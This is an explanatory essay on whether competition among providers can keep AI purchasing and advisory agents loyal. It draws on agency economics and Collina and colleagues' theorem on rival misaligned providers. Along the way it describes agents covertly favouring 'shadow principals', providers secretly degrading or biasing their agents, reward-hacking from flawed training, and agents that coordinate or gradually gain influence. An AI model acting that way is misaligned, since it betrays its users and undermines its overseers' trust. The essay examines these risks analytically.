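# Can market competition discipline AI agents that act for people and firms?

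## What market discipline of an AI agent would require

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions towards a goal someone has given it, with little step-by-step direction. Agents now search for and buy goods, book travel, negotiate prices and run office tasks. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. The company that builds the agent and supplies it to users is its provider. A business that uses an agent in its dealings with others, such as a retailer with an automated sales assistant, is a deployer. Market discipline is the pressure on a provider to serve its customers well because it will otherwise lose business. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether that pressure is enough to make AI agents loyal, careful and fair.

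The market for AI agents is young. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025, and Kolt (2025) treats the release as a turning point in *Governing AI Agents*. By November 2026, 54 per cent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted it to handle transactions for them (Wahba 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). In *Agentic AI*, Mousicos (2026) takes the success of Meta's agent Muse as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases, though retailers may not want agents on their sites.

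### Tools, agents and two gaps

A household whose washing machine has broken can use a price-comparison website to find a new one. Someone types in a size, sorts the results, reads a few reviews, picks a shop and pays. The website is a tool that does what its user directs. If the household instead tells a purchasing agent to replace the machine by Friday for under $600, the agent chooses the steps itself. It decides which shops to search, which reviews to trust, whether faster delivery is worth another $30, whether to take the extended warranty, and whether to ask the household about any of this.

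Kolt also distinguishes tools that leave a human largely in control from "actors" that pursue a goal on someone's behalf. In practice the distinction is blurry. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a spectrum that runs from simple programs that call other software to general agents that plan and criticise their own work.

An agent is useful because it is free to choose the steps it takes, but that freedom also creates problems because a household cannot state everything it wants. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout, and small errors in conveying them add up. The principal may fail to state a preference, or the agent may misread one that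 was stated clearly. A good agent also has to judge when to check with the principal before acting.

What customers want, Shahidi and colleagues write, is "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents". Faithfulness can fail in two quite different places.

One gap is commercial, between principal and provider. The household wants a good agent at a low price, while the provider wants profit and may have its own products to promote or business partners to please. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve while appearing to work only for its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes an example from OpenAI's Model Specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave. In the example, a model declines to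 give information about a competitor's product. A human agent who deprived a client of a benefit in that way would fall short of the legal duty of loyalty. The commercial gap can exist even if the software has no self-interest. Kolt observes that for-profit corporations develop the most advanced agents, and that these agents do not by default show users the single-minded loyalty the law expects of a human agent.

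The other is the training gap, between provider and model. Here the provider wants the household to get the best machine and trains the model to find it, but the resulting model aims at something slightly different. If the training rewards high customer ratings on the day of delivery, the model may learn to pick machines that look good that day. Today's training methods leave agents' aims opaque, so that, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) put it in *An Economy of AI Agents*, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

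Either gap can produce a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims different from its principal's, and the household usually can't tell which gap is to blame. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) covers both with the same mathematics, whether the provider built its own incentives into the model or tried for perfect alignment and missed. The difference matters greatly for market discipline, because losing customers can change a provider's aims but does not, by itself, show the provider how to train an aligned model.

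### What delegation costs

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divides these problems into hidden action and hidden information. In hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does or infer it from the result, because luck also affects the result. If the washing machine costs $580, the agent may have searched three shops instead of forty, or prices may have risen that week. In hidden information, the principal may see what the agent did but lacks the knowledge on which the agent acted. The household can see on the receipt which model the agent bought, but it has not read the nine hundred reviews, so it cannot judge whether they supported that choice. Arrow's standard case is the doctor and the patient. The patient goes to the doctor for the doctor's superior knowledge, but cannot check the doctor's diligence without having that knowledge too.

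Kolt applies this to AI agents both before and after a user delegates a task. Beforehand, the user has little idea whether a general assistant can do a specialised job. Afterwards, the user may still not know how well the agent did it, and the goals that are hardest to write into a performance measure also tend to be the hardest to check.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines agency cost as the sum of three amounts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the value the principal still forgoes because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones. Suppose the best available machine would be worth $200 more to the household than its price, and the one the agent buys is worth only $160 more than its price. The residual loss is $40. If the household also spends half an hour checking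 the order, time it values at $15, and the provider spends $5 per customer on an outside audit to reassure its users, the agency cost is $60.

That $60 does not prove that something has gone wrong. If choosing a machine unaided would have taken a Saturday that the household values at $100, delegation was still the better deal. Jensen and Meckling point out that calling agency costs wasteful because they exceed zero compares the real world with one in which compliance costs nothing. A market that disciplines agents well would still leave some agency cost. The useful comparison is with the best alternative that someone could actually set up.

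Better instructions help only to a point, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of contracts to explain why. A perfect contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody writes such contracts, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Designers face close parallels to each of these obstacles when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable.

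Their best-known example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then knocks over a vase someone puts in its path. A person hired to do the same job would walk around the vase, though the contract never mentioned one, because law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. The worker expects to pay for breakages, lose the job, or feel ashamed. Language models have absorbed much of this common sense from human writing since 2018, and a current purchasing agent hardly needs a rule against buying a machine too wide for the door. The remaining gaps are subtler, such as whether the household would accept a reconditioned machine or trade its purchase history for a $20 discount.

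Incompleteness also matters for competition because strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a repair shop that pays mechanics per completed repair, which gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs are needed. Customers who choose among AI agents by advertised savings likewise reward providers for a measurable part of the job.

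### The chain

For lost business to improve an agent, four things have to happen in order:

1. The customer notices that the service is poor.
2. The customer can leave, and has somewhere better to go.
3. The provider loses profit as a result.
4. The provider can repair the agent, and does.

An invented example shows how the links combine. A provider earns $60 a year from each of its 1,000 customers, or $60,000 in total. Making its agent search less thoroughly would save $6 a year in computing for every customer who stays. If 200 customers notice and 80 of them leave, the remaining 920 bring in $66 each, or $60,720, so the provider gains from the worse search. If 91 or more leave, it earns less than before. A vigilant minority can therefore protect everyone else if about one customer in eleven would leave, unless the provider can tell vigilant customers from careless ones and reserve the thorough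 search for the vigilant.

Stocker and Lehr worry most about whether users will notice that someone else is influencing their agent. Users cannot respond to an influence they cannot detect, and an agent can favour a shadow principal while its user remains convinced that they have sole control.

Jensen and Meckling's theory of company managers helps explain when the threat of leaving can discipline an AI agent. They argue that a manager can stray further from the owners' interests the more it costs to replace him. He can stray little if the job requires little knowledge specific to the firm, owners can easily judge his performance, and finding a successor is cheap. An AI agent that has spent two years learning a family's habits has a lot of specific knowledge, which makes it harder to replace. Jensen and Meckling also caution that competition won't drive a firm out if all its rivals have agency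 costs at least as large. Similarly, a household that switches from one careless agent to another disciplines neither, and agents may share faults where a few companies supply most of them.

Losing customers puts less direct pressure on an AI agent to improve than on a human one. A human estate agent who loses clients loses income and may try harder, but when customers leave an AI agent, the provider loses the income. For this reason, Kolt doubts that financial rewards and penalties, the usual remedies for agency problems, will change how an AI agent does its task. The provider's engineers have to fix the agent, and they may not know why the model behaves as it does, or may not have built it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that train their own underlying models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from those that adapt someone else's for particular uses, such as Harvey and Sierra.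 A company that loses customers because of a flaw in a model it adapted can complain to its supplier or change suppliers, but it may be unable to fix the flaw itself.

Across the four links, market discipline is better suited to closing the commercial gap, where a provider could serve its customers well but needs an incentive to do so. It works more slowly on the training gap, by making research into how to close it profitable.

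### What remains when every link holds

The standard account of what a market can achieve when customers notice everything, leave freely, and face providers who can fix any fault is the pair of welfare theorems that Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu established in the 1950s. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the theorems require that people can make every possible trade, including trades in future goods and in effects on third parties, with no trading costs, private information or market power. By the first theorem, voluntary trade then leads to an outcome in which no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. By the second, society can reach any final distribution it prefers through such a market if it first distributes the starting resources suitably. No real market meets these conditions, but they are useful as a checklist, and two of them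 point to harms that noticing, leaving and fixing cannot correct.

The first problem is the effect on third parties. To be sure of delivery by Friday, the household's agent might reserve a machine at six shops and cancel five. The household would be delighted and would recommend the agent to friends, but the shops and the shoppers who found nothing in stock would bear the cost. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction and is not in the price. Arrow treats road accidents and pollution as agency problems too, with the careless driver as the agent and the injured person as the principal. But the injured person never hired the driver and cannot hire a different one. In such cases greater loyalty to the customer can make matters worse, so Kolt wants agents to answer to more interests than those of their users.

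The other item is distribution. An outcome can satisfy the first welfare theorem while some people have almost nothing, because the market weights each person's wishes by the resources they bring to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that people cannot fully trade some of the things they value, such as the right to fair treatment.

Here, an agent is safe if it stays within what its principal has authorised and does not cause serious loss, to its principal or anyone else, through error or aims of its own. It is fair if it deals honestly with the other side and if the terms people get do not depend on who they are or how good an agent they can afford. The chain promotes only the part of safety that protects paying customers, and only up to the value of their custom. If a provider earns $60 a year from a household and its agent empties the household's bank account, the provider loses only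 that $60 a year when the household leaves, unless the news spreads or the law makes the provider pay.

AI agents will sometimes buy the wrong thing. Hadfield and Koh ask when such errors harm only the buyer and when they distort the market for everyone. They say prices remain sound if each buyer is too small to move the price and the errors are independent of one another and average out to zero.

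To see what the second condition does, suppose 10,000 households each buy one of two detergents, with half preferring A and half preferring B. If every agent has an independent one-in-ten chance of picking the wrong brand, about 1,000 households get the wrong detergent, but the mistakes nearly cancel out in total sales, and sales of A will typically be within 30 or so of the correct 5,000. Now suppose the agents share a bias. They always buy A for households that prefer it, but also buy A for one in ten of the households that prefer B. Only 500 households get the wrong brand, half as many as before, but A sells 5,500 and B 4,500, so both manufacturers plan around a misleading picture of what households prefer. Copies of the same model, serving millions of homes, are likely to err in the same direction. No household has much reason to switch agents over a detergent, and none can see the effect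 on the price. Harm to consumers is not certain, however. Hadfield and Koh point to a model in which a mismatch between agents' choices and people's preferences lowers prices so much that consumers gain on balance, even after accounting for the mistakes.

### Three views

Writers on the subject lean towards one of three positions. The first is that competition is largely enough. Collina and colleagues prove, for the settings they model, that a user facing several misaligned providers does about as well in equilibrium as with one perfectly aligned provider, so long as some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. No single provider has to be trustworthy for this to hold. The second is that competition works only inside legal rules. Hadfield and Koh note that trade through agents already depends on property, contract and agency law, which people built for human agents.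 AI agents may need equivalents, such as registration and licences, before markets for them function well. The third is that competition can make conduct worse, a possibility that Hadfield and Koh also raise but have not shown to occur. Principals who can set their agents' bargaining preferences at will may choose ever more stubborn negotiators, until deals that would have benefited both sides collapse. A provider might also win business by selling competing shops agents that are good at keeping prices high. The shops would have no reason to complain, and their shoppers would pay the higher prices.

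## How rivalry between providers can serve the customer

The most fully worked-out case for competition is a theorem by Collina and colleagues about a user who has no trustworthy provider. It assumes that each provider has a stake in what the user ends up doing, such as which drug she prescribes or which washing machine she buys, whether or not she used that provider's model to decide. Rivalry helps her because a provider that dislikes the choice a competitor is steering her toward can win her over with better advice. The result doesn't depend on providers fearing the loss of subscribers.

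### A game between biased advisers

The user must choose an action, a, without knowing some fact about the world, y, that determines which action is best. Her utility, u(a, y), is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the action turns out for her. Each of k providers knows something about y and has its own score, U₁ to Uₖ, for what she does. The game has four steps:

1. The providers all commit at once to a conversation rule, which fixes how their model will reply to anything the user writes. In real life, they train a model and release it.
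2. The user studies the rules and decides how she will question the models and act on their answers.
3. Chance settles the fact y, and the user talks to the models.
4. She acts, and everyone receives their score.

The providers are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can raise its own score by changing its rule while the others keep theirs.

No provider's score has to resemble the user's. Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted average of the providers' scores, plus a constant, stays close to hers for every action and every fact:

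|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, and ε is the largest error in the average. The constant c doesn't change anyone's choice because it adds the same amount to every action's score. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the providers' scores, so the condition requires the user's own score to lie in or near that hull.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

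Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical models that drug companies sponsor. In a version with invented numbers, a doctor chooses between drugs A and B and scores each treatment out of 100. For six patients in ten, A scores 70 and B scores 60, and for the other four the scores are reversed. She cannot tell the two groups apart, but an AI adviser can, and Company A and Company B each offer her one. Both companies care about the patient exactly as she does, but each adds a bonus b of 20 points to the score whenever she prescribes its own drug.

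Either adviser alone is badly misaligned, because its company would rather sell its own drug than one that is 10 points better for the patient. But the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so exactly one company collects the bonus, and the average of the two companies' scores is always u + b/2, which is the doctor's own score plus 10. The condition holds exactly because the bias adds the same constant to the average whichever drug she prescribes.

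Suppose Company A's adviser recommends drug A to everyone and the doctor follows the advice. She and Company B, which never collects its bonus, each average 66 points a patient, while Company A averages 86. If Company B now offers to match each patient to the right drug, the doctor switches, because her average rises to 70. Company B's average rises to 78, since four patients in ten now earn it the bonus. Company A drops to 82 and cannot win her back, because nobody can offer her more than 70. Company B might prefer to be slightly less than fully honest, but that would not last. The two companies' scores always add up to twice the doctor's plus 20, so whenever she gets less than 70, at least one company would gain by becoming fully honest, and she would follow its advice.

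If Company A sponsors both advisers, each adviser's score is u + 20 for drug A and u for drug B, and so is any weighted average of the two advisers' scores. Subtracting the best constant, 10, still leaves an error of 10 points, or b/2, on each drug. When both advisers recommend A to everyone, each scores 86. Switching to honesty would lower that to 82, so neither switches, and the doctor's score stays at 66. Adding more advisers with the same sponsor would not help her.

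Real markets probably fall in between. If the doctor could also prescribe an unsponsored generic, the average of two rival companies' scores would include a 10-point bonus for each branded drug and none for the generic. The error would then be 5 points, and the theorem would limit her loss to 10 points. Rivalry can cancel biases that differ between providers, but not those they share. For instance, providers of shopping agents may promote competing shops, but they all gain when their customers buy more.

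### What the user has to do

The general proof works like the doctor's example. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. Each provider's gain from switching is therefore zero or negative, and so is the weighted sum of those gains, which means the switch does not raise the weighted average of the providers' scores. That average tracks the user's score to within ε both before and after the switch, so the switch could raise her score by at most 2ε. She is therefore already within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. Adding the gains together is valid only if the user would get the same outcome whichever provider switched. Collina and colleagues ensure this in three ways, each of which requires something different of her.

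The researchers assume that a perfectly aligned model could teach a customer exactly which action is best if she consults every model before each decision. She would then act on that knowledge regardless of who provided it.

They can relax this to a rough idea of how good each action is, but she then has to behave predictably. She must report her honest beliefs in every round of conversation and choose by quantal response, a standard model of imperfect rationality in which she is more likely, but not certain, to pick actions that look better. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to λ times its estimated utility, so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Her information and the models' must also be substitutes, roughly meaning that what she knows is less useful to someone who already has the models' information. The guarantee is extremely loose. With ten possible actions and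 λ = 50, imperfect choice lowers her utility by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but reducing the formula's allowance for misjudged actions to about 0.14 takes some 10²⁹ rounds of conversation. Actual conversations may settle far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The most practical version needs no assumption about what each party knows. The user tries every model, then uses only the one that serves her best on average, much as a firm picks a single supplier after a trial. In any equilibrium, she again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her.

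### Rivals have to respond to each other

Just collecting opinions from advisers with opposite biases does not always give a user the same benefit. In an appendix, Collina and colleagues give a courtroom example in which it fails. Two defendants in three are guilty, and a judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores only when the judge convicts (2 if the defendant is guilty, 1 if not), and the defence lawyer scores only when the judge acquits (2 if the defendant is innocent, 1 if guilty). Their scores add up to the judge's, so the condition holds.

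Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor says "guilty" every time, because with no further information the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" of every innocent defendant and of half the guilty ones. When the defence lawyer says "innocent", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits in a tie. Her average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would also average 5/3 by ignoring both lawyers and convicting everyone, so she gains nothing from their advice.

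Once the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's strategy into account, the prosecutor does better by telling the truth, because this doubles the share of guilty defendants who go to prison. The condition on biases was met all along, but competition was missing. The same could happen to a customer who consults two shopping agents if each provider designed its agent for people who never ask for a second opinion.

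### Experiments

Collina and colleagues tested how well a mix of real models could match a person, using stand-ins for the person. They began with 1,000 moral scenarios from a research collection called ETHICS. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. They instructed it to answer as an everyday person with common sense and to score each action from 0 to 100. A larger model rephrased those instructions in 100 ways, and each rephrasing produced a slightly different adviser. In a second test, on films, average human ratings from the MovieLens database served as the user's ratings, and the advisers came from 100 rephrasings of instructions to rate films like an average viewer. The researchers chose each adviser's weight in the mix using part of the data and measured errors on the rest.

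With all 100 advisers, the best non-negative mix had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single adviser's on ETHICS and about 75 per cent lower on MovieLens. On average, only 18 advisers had any weight in the mix on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Advisers based on six contrasting characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, gave similar results. To test real opinions, the researchers used OpinionQA, which pairs answers to Pew Research surveys with those of nine language models. They drew 50 respondents from each of four surveys. Mixes of models consistently fitted these people better than the best single model, and the error generally fell as more models were added.

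These results make the condition more plausible but don't establish it. The theorem depends on the mix's largest error, whereas the experiments measured its average squared error, which can halve while the largest error stays the same. On ETHICS, the "user" and all her advisers were also the same language model under different instructions. A plain average of the advisers did poorly, and on MovieLens it did even worse than the best single adviser, which suggests that the advisers shared errors that did not cancel out. Only carefully chosen weights overcame this problem.

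The researchers also computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one provider, using three tables of scores. Two were invented, each with three possible facts and five providers. In the third, from MovieLens, the providers had the tastes of fans of six film genres and the user had those of the average viewer. The simulated providers took turns changing their rules until none could gain, and the researchers separately searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. She never did worse than the theorem guarantees. She occasionally only matched that guarantee, but usually did better. In most cases, she already gained significantly when a second provider was added to the first. The games involved no companies or language models, so they check the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real providers would behave.

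### Fixed models, good judges and different errors

The theorem assumes that providers keep to the behaviour they commit to. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model is slow and expensive and that its weights stay fixed after release. But a provider can change the instructions and filters around a model overnight. In the doctor's case, Company B could be honest during the trial, then start recommending its own drug for borderline patients once she had signed a contract. The researchers accept that theoretical models that do not assume commitment may become more relevant as agents remember more and change over time.

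They also assume that the user draws correct conclusions from all the models' output and knows which model serves her best. Real customers may be unable to judge an agent that well.

The researchers argue that differences between providers' errors could help narrow the training gap. If every provider aims at the user's true utility and misses at random, the errors average out across enough models. By their formula, with ten actions, 100 possible facts and equal weights, 530 independently trained models would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of keeping the error below 0.1. Far fewer might be enough with better-chosen weights, but only a few companies train leading models, and two agents built on the same model are hardly independent attempts at alignment.

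### When users want different things

A single user can represent a whole market only if everyone in it wants the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users with different aims and finds that the outcome depends heavily on whether providers can treat those users differently.

Suppose a provider gains 1 point if Ann learns the right answer to a question and 2 points if Bea does not, while its rival has the same preferences with Ann and Bea swapped. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, telling one woman means telling both. A provider then earns 1 point by giving the answer and 2 by withholding it, so both withhold it and neither woman learns it. If the providers can personalise their models, the first tells Ann and the second tells Bea, so both women learn the answer and each provider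 earns 1 point instead of 2. More generally, every user of personalised models does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that has the information all the competing providers share. This holds if each provider's score splits into a separate part for each user, and a weighted sum of the providers' parts for any given user approximates her utility.

When all users get the same model, a new user can worsen the advice that existing users receive. Collina and colleagues describe a provider that tells its only user the truth, giving her a score of 1. A second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, so it stops informing anyone, and the first user's score falls to 2/3. Users of a shared model are protected under a stricter condition, again with some further assumptions, that each provider's score is close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities. On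 OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, the errors in meeting this condition were about 40 per cent larger than for the personalised condition.

In this theory, personalisation helps because each user can tell how well her own version serves her. If some users cannot tell, personalisation lets providers reserve the better agent for vigilant customers.

### How much can a misaligned agent take?

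Competition may limit users' losses even where they cannot get the benefits of perfect alignment. Economists measure part of those losses as agency rent, which is what an agent earns above the minimum needed to get the job done because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does.

An invented example shows how the rent arises. A careful search for a washing machine costs a provider $4 in computing, and a careless one costs almost nothing. The machine turns out well nine times in ten after a careful search and five times in ten after a careless one. The household sees only how the machine turns out, so it pays a bonus for a good one. The bonus must be at least $10 to make careful searching as profitable as careless searching, since 0.9 × $10 − $4 and 0.5 × $10 both equal $5. The household then pays $9 on average for work that costs $4, and the $5 difference is the provider's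 rent. Now suppose a rival offers an agent whose search records let the household catch most careless work, so that a careless search earns the bonus only one time in ten. A $5 bonus is enough for this agent, and the rent falls to 50 cents. Providers without such records could also compete by offering new customers up to $5 off in advance, which would pass the rent to customers while keeping the $10 bonus in place.

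The argument over what such rents imply for AI began with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He fears that machine learning will make easily measured goals, such as profit or a low number of complaints, much easier to pursue than what people really care about, and that systems which seek influence will gradually gain it. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) took this as a prediction of enormous agency losses and replied that research on agency doesn't support it. Agency problems grow when agents can hide more, results are noisier, agents are harder to replace, or agents can coordinate, but economists have not found that they grow when agents are smarter. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom would be worse off with cleverer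 candidates to choose from.

Christiano replied that the child does suffer if the neighbouring ruler also gets cleverer advisers, because keeping up means delegating more and more decisions that the child cannot follow. He also noted that the standard models make the principal as clever as the agent. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for models with a less rational principal and, after consulting several contract theorists, found two papers. So the literature Hanson relies on has hardly examined the case in dispute.

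Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario requires huge rents. He said that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich, and that people would lose their share of influence over the future even while growing wealthier. Theories of agency can estimate what agents earn but not what they later do with it. Most of them also don't cover a principal who is unaware that a disastrous action is possible, or a world in which courts cannot enforce contracts against AI systems. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had pointed out the enforcement problem. Carlier and Davidson are less worried about it, because they expect people to stop using agents they can't hold to a contract. The review did not change Hanson's mind. He said that one can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions, and that those who think AI is a special case should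 build the model that shows it.

Carlier and Davidson's most useful point about market discipline is that competition among AI agents might be unusually fierce, because copying an AI agent takes almost no time, while training a second human expert takes years. They quote an argument from economics that a principal who auctions a job among several agents can pick the one with the smallest incentive problem, and so pay the smallest rent. But copies of one agent all have the same incentive problem, so customers need rival designs to have that choice. Copies may also coordinate easily, which Hanson himself lists among the things that make agency problems worse.

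Some agency losses also arise inside a product, where the customer cannot shop around. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider products in which a supervising AI agent assigns subtasks to specialised agents that have information the supervisor lacks. If a specialised agent pursues a goal of its own, the customer sees only a somewhat worse final result, and she can replace only the whole product, not the agent at fault.

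### Does competition make a company try harder?

A provider is also a company, whose managers may put in less effort than they could. Economists call this managerial slack, and their theories differ on whether competition reduces it.

In *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (1983), Oliver Hart supposes that owners can see profits but not costs. When costs fall across an industry, a hired manager can reach the usual profit target with less work. But rivals run by their owners respond to the lower costs by producing more, which pushes the price down, so the manager has to work harder to reach the target. The result depends on the odd assumption that managers badly need a certain income and place no value on earning more. In *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack* (1988), David Scharfstein assumes that managers do value extra income and finds that competition can then lead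 them to work less.

Klaus Schmidt separates two effects in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997). Competition makes a poorly run firm more likely to fail, so managers who fear for their jobs work harder. But it also reduces profits, which can make an improvement less valuable to the owners and give them less reason to pay managers to achieve it. The net effect on managers' effort can be positive or negative.

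Fierce price competition can weaken a provider's incentive to pay for the research that would narrow the training gap. Suppose fixing an agent's tendency to misread delivery dates would cost a provider $3 million and attract 100,000 customers for a year. If the provider makes $60 on each customer, the fix brings in $6 million, which more than covers its cost. If a price war has cut that to $20, the fix brings in only $2 million and is not worth paying for unless the company would fail without it.

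### Scattered knowledge and cheap search

So far the alternative to competition has been a perfectly aligned provider. Friedrich Hayek's case for markets starts from the claim that nobody could know enough to be one. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and is often local and short-lived. No planner could collect it all, but prices let people act on what they know without anyone collecting it.

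Agents could carry more of this knowledge into markets. A household with an electric car might need 30 kilowatt-hours by morning. Electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour at six in the evening and 10 cents at two in the morning, so an agent that waits to charge the car saves $6. Then one evening somebody has to get to hospital and the battery is still empty. The family discovers that it would gladly pay an extra $2 a night to have the first 10 kilowatt-hours put in straight away. No provider could have looked up this preference, because the family didn't know it had one. If several providers compete, some will offer an evening reserve and others won't, and customers' choices will reveal who values it. This is why Hayek later called competition a discovery procedure. The process works here only if the family can see what its agent did and why, since otherwise it learns that the car was empty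 but not what to change.

Shahidi and colleagues add an argument based on transaction costs, the time and money spent finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain much of how firms and markets are organised. They consist largely of human time, and an agent can gather dozens of quotes at once for very little. People would then also do things that were never worth the trouble, such as getting five offers for a small repair. Someone who buys a home once a decade could bargain using what an agent has learned from millions of past sales. Shahidi and colleagues also cite encouraging early evidence on AI in hiring. In one study, job seekers did better after an interview with an AI system than with a human, and in another, an algorithm that helped with written applications raised hiring rates significantly.

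Cheap search should strengthen competition among agents too. A household that can get a second opinion for a few cents can have one agent criticise another's choice of washing machine. Collina and colleagues list this among the strategies open to the user they describe. Providers that expect such checks have less to gain from biasing their advice.

Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that markets full of agents may not work well. Adopting an agent can make sense for every customer and firm but produce a poor result for them collectively, especially where agents are imperfectly aligned or some people know more than others. Platforms may also shut out rival agents. Training a model is very expensive, but running an agent on one is much cheaper, so a household may one day choose among dozens of agents that all depend on two or three models.

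## What customers can observe, and when reputation works

A user who tries several agents and keeps the best one has to be able to tell which is best, and how easily she can do so depends on what she is buying. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them.

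After a car repair, the driver knows that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new pump or whether the garage fitted one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still have this worry after they have paid the bill. A household that uses a purchasing agent to buy a washing machine has the same reasons to worry. The agent can add an unnecessary $60 warranty, or search three shops when the plan promises forty. The household still gets a working machine, so it can't detect either problem from how well the machine washes clothes.

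Most of an agent's tasks have some features of each kind:

| Task | Visible before hiring the agent | Visible afterwards | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a washing machine | Subscription price, shops covered | Delivery date, whether the machine works | Whether another shop had the same machine for less |
| Booking a hotel | Subscription price, hotels covered | Noise, cleanliness | Whether a better room was free at that price |
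| Negotiating a phone bill | The agent's fee | The new bill | How low the phone company would have gone |
| Preparing a tax return | Price, types of income covered | Whether the tax office accepts it | Deductions the agent missed |

Customers often hire an agent for the part of the work they can't observe. A household that could easily check a search of forty shops would hardly need anyone to do the search. It is also easier to show that a search was poor than to confirm that it was good. One cheaper offer for the same machine proves that the agent missed something, but a household that looks for ten minutes and finds none has learned very little.

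### Lemons

George Akerlof described what can happen when buyers can't judge quality in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his main example. Suppose a careful agent is worth $100 a year to a household and costs its provider $80 to run, while a careless one is worth $40 and costs $20. Half the agents are careful, but households can't tell which, so they will pay at most the average value of $70. Careful providers would lose $10 on every customer, so they leave. Households realise that only careless agents remain and will now pay no more than $40.

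Every household would have paid $90 for a careful agent, and a careful provider would have accepted it. They never make the deal because the household cannot tell whether it is getting a careful agent. With these numbers, careful providers survive only if at least two in three agents are careful, since the average value is then $80 or more.

The seller of a used car has to sell the car he has, but a provider can change its agent every month. A careful provider may therefore be tempted to become careless, though one that hopes to keep its customers for years could lose their business by doing so.

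### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing repeat business keeps a seller honest. Carl Shapiro published a related model in 1983. The core of the argument needs one customer and four quantities:

- m is the provider's monthly profit from serving the customer honestly.
- g is the extra profit from cheating once, for instance by skipping most of a search.
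- q is the chance that the customer finds out and leaves.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next month.

A customer who leaves takes away next month's profit and that of every month after it. In today's money, that is δm + δ²m + δ³m and so on, which adds up to δm/(1 − δ). The provider loses this sum with probability q, so honesty pays if

q · δ · m / (1 − δ) ≥ g

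A provider that plans to cheat every month, rather than once, faces exactly the same condition.

Let m be $10, δ be 0.99 and g be $20. The customer's future business is then worth $990. If q is 5 per cent, cheating costs the provider $49.50 on average, which is more than the $20 it gains, so it stays honest. If q is 1 per cent, the average cost is only $9.90, so the provider cheats. The threshold is just over 2 per cent, so customers needn't be very vigilant.

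Suppose a price war cuts m to $2. The future business is then worth $198, and even with q at 5 per cent the expected loss is back to $9.90. The provider would stay honest only if customers caught it cheating about one time in ten. Price competition can erode the profit that makes a reputation worth keeping. In the textbook extreme, where competition removes all profit, no chance of detection is high enough to keep the provider honest.

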